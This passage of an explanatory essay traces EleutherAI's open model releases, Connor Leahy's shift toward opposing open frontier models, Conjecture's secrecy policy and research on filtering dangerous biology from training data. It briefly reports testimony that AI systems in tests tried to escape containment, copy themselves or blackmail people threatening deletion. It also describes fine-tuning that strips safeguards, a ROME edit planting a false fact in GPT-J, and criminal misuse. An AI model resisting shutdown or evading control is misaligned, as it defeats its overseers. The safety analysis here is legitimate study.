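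GPT-NeoX-20B seemed to have the strongest research case, but it contributed less than its size suggests. Carlini and colleagues left it out of their study because its training setup differed from that of the smaller models. EleutherAI had promised its partly trained copies to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time it wrote its retrospective on 2022. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how abilities develop during training. For this kind of research, a well-planned set of smaller models was more useful than one large model. Within a week, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about it.

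EleutherAI's most direct contribution to safety came later and used none of the 2021 weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the UK government's AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open models safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. They screened the training text for biology that could help someone make a weapon, first with a keyword list and then, in one version, with a small model that classified the flagged documents. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text, and compared them on questions about related but harmless biology.

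The filtered models had learned much less of this biology and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The best rival method trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics, but even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid that protection. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, however, and none of the defences tested survived an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

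The experiment changes what a model learns in the first place, so neither a paid interface nor the weights of a finished model would have been any use. Smaller models could have given a first indication. Other groups were filtering data for models of under 2 billion parameters at about the same time, and one of them tested its models against 500 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues showed that the protection holds in a larger model under a much longer attack. That work required people who could train such a model and were free to publish the details. Several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

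Some of this benefit only offsets a danger that open release creates, since a company that keeps its weights private can monitor and block users instead. Filtering can help such companies too. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company could train a model without the dangerous material and let only trusted users look it up.

### Misuse of GPT-J

People have publicly misused GPT-J. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racism, and had bots post thousands of its messages there without telling the other users. In 2023 someone on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that reportedly ran on GPT-J. When security researchers tried it, it wrote a convincing fraudulent email. The same year Mithril Security used ROME to plant a false fact in GPT-J and uploaded the result under a name that resembled EleutherAI's,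 to show how easily a doctored model could spread.

Meng and colleagues had warned of that kind of abuse when they published ROME. Research on the method has since produced a partial defence. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the simple mathematical form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone has changed.

These cases fit Leahy's expectation of limited harm and are far from the catastrophe he had ruled out for models of this size. But they are also cases that somebody wanted others to notice, and quieter fraud or propaganda with downloaded copies would leave little trace. Such misuse need not be expensive either. Cottier estimated that generating as much text as 1% of all tweets, every day for a year, would cost about $160,000 for computing with BLOOM and $250,000 in wages.

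Withholding GPT-J might not have prevented the two malicious uses. Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model was public before Kilcher built his bots, and by the time WormGPT appeared, its seller could have chosen from several public models larger than any EleutherAI had released.

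## Leahy's position after EleutherAI, 2022 to 2026

Leahy announced Conjecture in April 2022, two months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. The new company would do alignment research and keep its results private by default. When a reader asked whether he had changed his mind about openness, Leahy replied that this policy was "a bit of change" from EleutherAI, which would carry on as before.

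### Conjecture's disclosure rule

Leahy gave two reasons for the rule. First, he thought serious alignment work would almost certainly turn up ways to make models more capable, since a model that does what its user wants is also more useful. Someone trying only to understand a network might stumble on a change that made it five times more efficient. Second, nobody can take such an idea back once it is public. He compared the rule to a seat belt. He expected Conjecture to publish most of its work eventually, especially on interpretability, but wanted time to think first. The company would also keep its models private unless there was a good case for releasing a particular one.

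Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, turned this into a procedure. Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Only listed individuals could know about a secret project, and only listed groups about a private one. Any new technical project that might conceivably advance capabilities would start as secret. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. He had access to every secret project. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

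The policy included a short calculation to show why even colleagues should not share everything. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the 30th power, or 21%. At 99% each, it is only 74%. EleutherAI, by contrast, had done almost all its work in channels that anyone could join.

Conjecture even told staff not to let outsiders know that it was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because that could draw attention to the technique. This fits Leahy's view in 2021 that most of the damage from GPT-3 came from people knowing it was possible. But the same reasoning counts against EleutherAI, which had said publicly for a year and a half that it was copying GPT-3. In a long interview later in 2022, Leahy answered that everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had already known about scaling,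 and that critics were judging with hindsight. That may be true of those three laboratories, but Conjecture's rule covered even techniques that its rivals could already read about.

His first reason for secrecy also complicates the 2021 argument. If alignment research often makes models stronger, outsiders who study released weights and publish what they find will sometimes make models stronger too. In another answer from Conjecture's early days, Leahy considered this and wrote that access to weights would help interpretability and alignment research more than it would hasten dangerous AI, but he didn't estimate either effect.

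Leahy also wanted a company where it "costs you zero social capital" to argue for keeping something secret. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind met resistance when they wanted to withhold the company's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train better models with the same computing power. The same concern had led him to withhold his GPT-2 copy in 2019. Conjecture published its policy partly so that others would adopt similar ones. It later said that many people had supported the idea in conversation but that no other organisation had publicly committed to it.

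### Leahy's denials of a reversal

In the same April 2022 reply, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and would not, for example, release a model that surpassed the state of the art.

In the interview later that year, Leahy said EleutherAI had discovered at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group published that idea later, and Leahy did not name the other. Holding back a simple trick that makes existing models better at reasoning shows restraint, but the evidence is Leahy's own recollection. He believed he had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who could confirm it.

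In that interview he also said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake". He did not think it was, but he did not consider it unreasonable to disagree. In favour of the release, he cited work on editing facts by David Bau's group and research on the smaller GPT-Neo models by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. He added that the hands-on knowledge he had gained was very useful in setting up Conjecture. That knowledge came from training the models, and EleutherAI would have gained it without publishing them.

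Leahy explained his reasoning most fully in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast recorded in the second half of 2022. He said that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea", but did not say which. He still thought that the kind of language models then available did more good than harm in researchers' hands. He compared them to electricity, which people once feared and are now glad to have. He added that nuclear weapons also use electricity, but nobody would treat them the same way. He expected that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous AI system, and hoped that withholding it would then be acceptable. Several groups loosely connected with EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, and he strongly disagreed with them.

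After he stopped leading EleutherAI, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing". He said EleutherAI had never released anything that would push the capabilities frontier.

The documents support Leahy on the narrow point. His 2021 post made an exception for a model of unprecedented size, and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper tied its argument to the circumstances of that release. His remark about the frontier is true only if the comparison includes companies' private models, because EleutherAI repeatedly released the largest publicly downloadable model of its kind. The new default also mattered more than "a bit of change" suggests. People at both organisations could believe in deciding case by case, but when nobody was sure about an idea, the default at EleutherAI was to keep it public, while Conjecture's was to keep it secret.

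### The case against open frontier models

From 2023 Leahy campaigned for governments to restrain the most advanced AI. In March that year he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2024 Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*, which brought together their arguments about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Alfour co-founded Conjecture and was its chief technology officer. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he would become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence.

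On 1 December 2025, Leahy spoke about open models to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). He compared AI with nuclear technology, saying that uranium ore is bulky and that centrifuges are hard to build and easy to see from space. Data centres are similarly conspicuous, he said, but the open-sourcing of many AI systems presented "novel difficulties". He said the first superintelligence would probably be a computer file "that can probably never be deleted", and its makers might not recognise what they had built until it was too late. He added that developers already discover abilities in their models long after training them.

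Leahy made the irreversibility argument in his own words, and used it to argue that governments should regulate the development of such systems, because a system already exists by the time anyone decides whether to release it. Alfour, sitting beside him, was the one who told the committee that governments should limit the open-sourcing of models "because once they're there, you cannot take them back". Alfour described current models, data centres and scaffolding as possible precursors of superintelligence. He said that as technology improves, superintelligence becomes easier to build and more things count as precursors.

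AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* is more explicit about removable safeguards than Leahy was at these hearings. It argues that if a developer released an AGI openly, or failed to protect it from theft, many people would get copies and sooner or later some copies would have no guardrails. The risk of theft means that keeping weights private protects the public only as well as the company secures its computers.

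In December, Leahy proposed that the law hold AI developers liable for harm, because they are better placed than users to prevent it. A company that sells access to its model can reduce the risk of harm by watching for misuse and closing accounts. The publisher of an open model would be liable for what strangers did with copies it could not monitor or shut down, so strict liability might end open releases of powerful models even without a ban. Leahy did not spell out this consequence.

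Another argument is that if today's models are already close to AGI and lack only the right scaffolding, releasing weights lets thousands of people search for that scaffolding through inexpensive experiments. A participant in a 2024 online discussion of open weights said that, as far as they understood, Leahy considered this the most likely path to AGI. Alfour's list of precursors comes close to this view, but the full argument is attributed to Leahy only secondhand. It would also explain why someone might object to releasing a model that is far from dangerous by itself.

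### Principle, facts and forecasts

Leahy may have come to oppose open frontier models because his principles, the models themselves, or his expectations about the future had changed.

| Question | Leahy in 2022 | Leahy in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers release their models? | Some of them, for specific reasons | Open release makes AI harder to control |
| Can researchers understand neural networks? | Largely, and "very soon" | They understand perhaps less than 3% so far |
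| Can people agree not to build something? | Telling people not to do AI is "hopeless" | Regulating superintelligence worldwide is hard but tractable |
| When might AI match or surpass people? | Possibly within five years | Human-level AI plausibly within a couple of years, superintelligence soon after |

Leahy has consistently held since at least 2022 that some systems are too dangerous to release, and he did not disown the 2021 releases in any of the later statements described here. When he testified to Canada's Senate on 15 April 2026, he introduced himself as a former head of the "open source research collective EleutherAI". He expressed no regret about that work and did not discuss open weights, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026).

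GPT-J could barely add three-digit numbers, but on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Leahy described systems that could solve doctoral-level mathematics problems and manage a person's inbox. He told the senators that in some tests AI systems had tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers or blackmail people who threatened to delete them. Someone who thought GPT-J was safe enough to release could oppose releasing these systems on the same principles.

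Leahy's expected dates for advanced AI moved less than his public warnings might suggest. In 2022, Conjecture was already planning for the possibility of transformative AI within five years, and Leahy thought even a 30% chance of this justified the planning. In April 2026, he said experts widely expected superintelligence within two to five years.

Leahy changed his mind more clearly about whether anyone could stop AI development. In 2022 he told the Open Source Initiative that shutting down AI was "neither feasible nor desirable", since it was too profitable and people could not coordinate. By April 2026 he wanted governments to make it illegal to try to build a superintelligence, and to enforce the ban with the police and, if necessary, the military. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, since he told the House of Commons that he still enjoyed many AI products and did not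 want to halt all AI. But the case for releasing GPT-J had relied on the idea that others would build such models anyway, and someone who believes governments can stop people from building a dangerous system has much less reason to accept that.

His view of interpretability also changed. In 2022 he called it "completely false" that neural networks were impossible to understand, and he saw easy discoveries everywhere. In 2025 and 2026 he repeated a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people perhaps understood 3% of how these systems work, and called even that an overestimate. The main benefit he had claimed for release in 2021 was access for interpretability researchers. If the research has fallen so far behind, that benefit has been smaller than he hoped, although the remaining researchers need access just as much.

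### Power, scrutiny and defence

Supporters of open models object that a few companies will decide who may use AI, and for what, if only they hold the weights. Leahy distrusts those companies too. He told the senators that they behaved like rogue states and wanted power as well as money. On The Great Simplification he said that he would trust no person, group or even ethical principle with the power of a superintelligence, and he argues that nobody should build one.

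That answer depends on governments restraining the companies as well. If governments limited open models first and never agreed on the rest, they would strengthen the companies Leahy distrusts. Alfour proposed both measures together, with a ban on research programmes aimed at superintelligence, but a government could easily adopt only the part that large companies do not mind.

Leahy's view of the danger also conflicts with the hope that spreading AI widely would keep any one owner in check. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that he expected millions or billions of AIs, with different tasks, to compete for resources and political control until people no longer mattered. He did not expect a single AI to take over from one computer. Wide distribution would add to the number of competing AIs. This is the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and evidence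 from today's models cannot settle it because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

EleutherAI's case for letting outsiders examine models, instead of trusting companies to do it, has held up better. In the 2024 discussion, one participant added that publishing finished weights should help safety research more than capabilities research, because much safety research examines a finished model, while capabilities research is mostly about how to train a better one. But another participant pointed out that Stable Diffusion's users had quickly invented ways to control, combine and improve such models. Both are right about part of the field, but neither measured which effect was larger.

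EleutherAI's work on filtering training text partly addresses the problem of removable safeguards, but filtering only removes knowledge of a subject. It is hard to see what text anyone could filter out to stop a model from being good at planning or AI research, the abilities that worry Leahy most.

At the December hearing, Michael Barrett, a Canadian MP, asked whether Canada could use AI models to protect itself from ones built by hostile states. Alfour largely agreed that it could with present systems. He said that until someone builds a superintelligence, countries gain from having stronger AI and there is a real race. After that, he said, everyone loses, whoever built it. When a senator asked Leahy about using AI to police other AI, he said that many press releases claimed to offer this, but that no adequate effort existed to police AI smarter than people.

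So the defence argument is strongest for models like today's, and Leahy and Alfour's objection for much more powerful ones. Leahy and Alfour can agree with many supporters of open models about a particular release and still disagree about the level of capability at which open releases should stop.

### The 2021 rule applied to 2026

By 2026 open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared the two groups by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Open models such as DeepSeek R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had repeatedly caught up, but closed models still made the big advances. These ratings measure which answers people prefer, so they are weak evidence of how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

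An open model that trails the frontier almost by definition meets the 2021 release rule's condition that others have already built something comparable. This condition restricts releases less as the lag shortens.

The rule also required experience of how dangerous such models are, which is harder to get. GPT-3 had been in use for about a year when GPT-J, a much weaker model, came out. A developer that follows a closed model after a few months has less time to learn from it, and can learn only from a version that someone else monitors. If the closed model has a dangerous ability, its owner can block certain requests, retrain it or withdraw it. The publisher of an open model can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded. Leahy's point that developers often discover abilities late therefore matters much more for the open model, even if the two are equally capable. To meet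 this condition in 2026, a developer would have to fine-tune its own model to remove the safeguards, give it good scaffolding, and test it in that form before release.

In the 2024 discussion, a participant who did not object to the open models of the time asked that anyone releasing a model near the frontier say clearly what would make them stop, which would be more useful than EleutherAI's quadrillion-parameter limit.

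Researchers now need the weights of a new model less urgently in one respect, because they can already download one that is nearly as good. A new release helps them most when it can do something earlier open models could not, but people also have the least experience with those new abilities.
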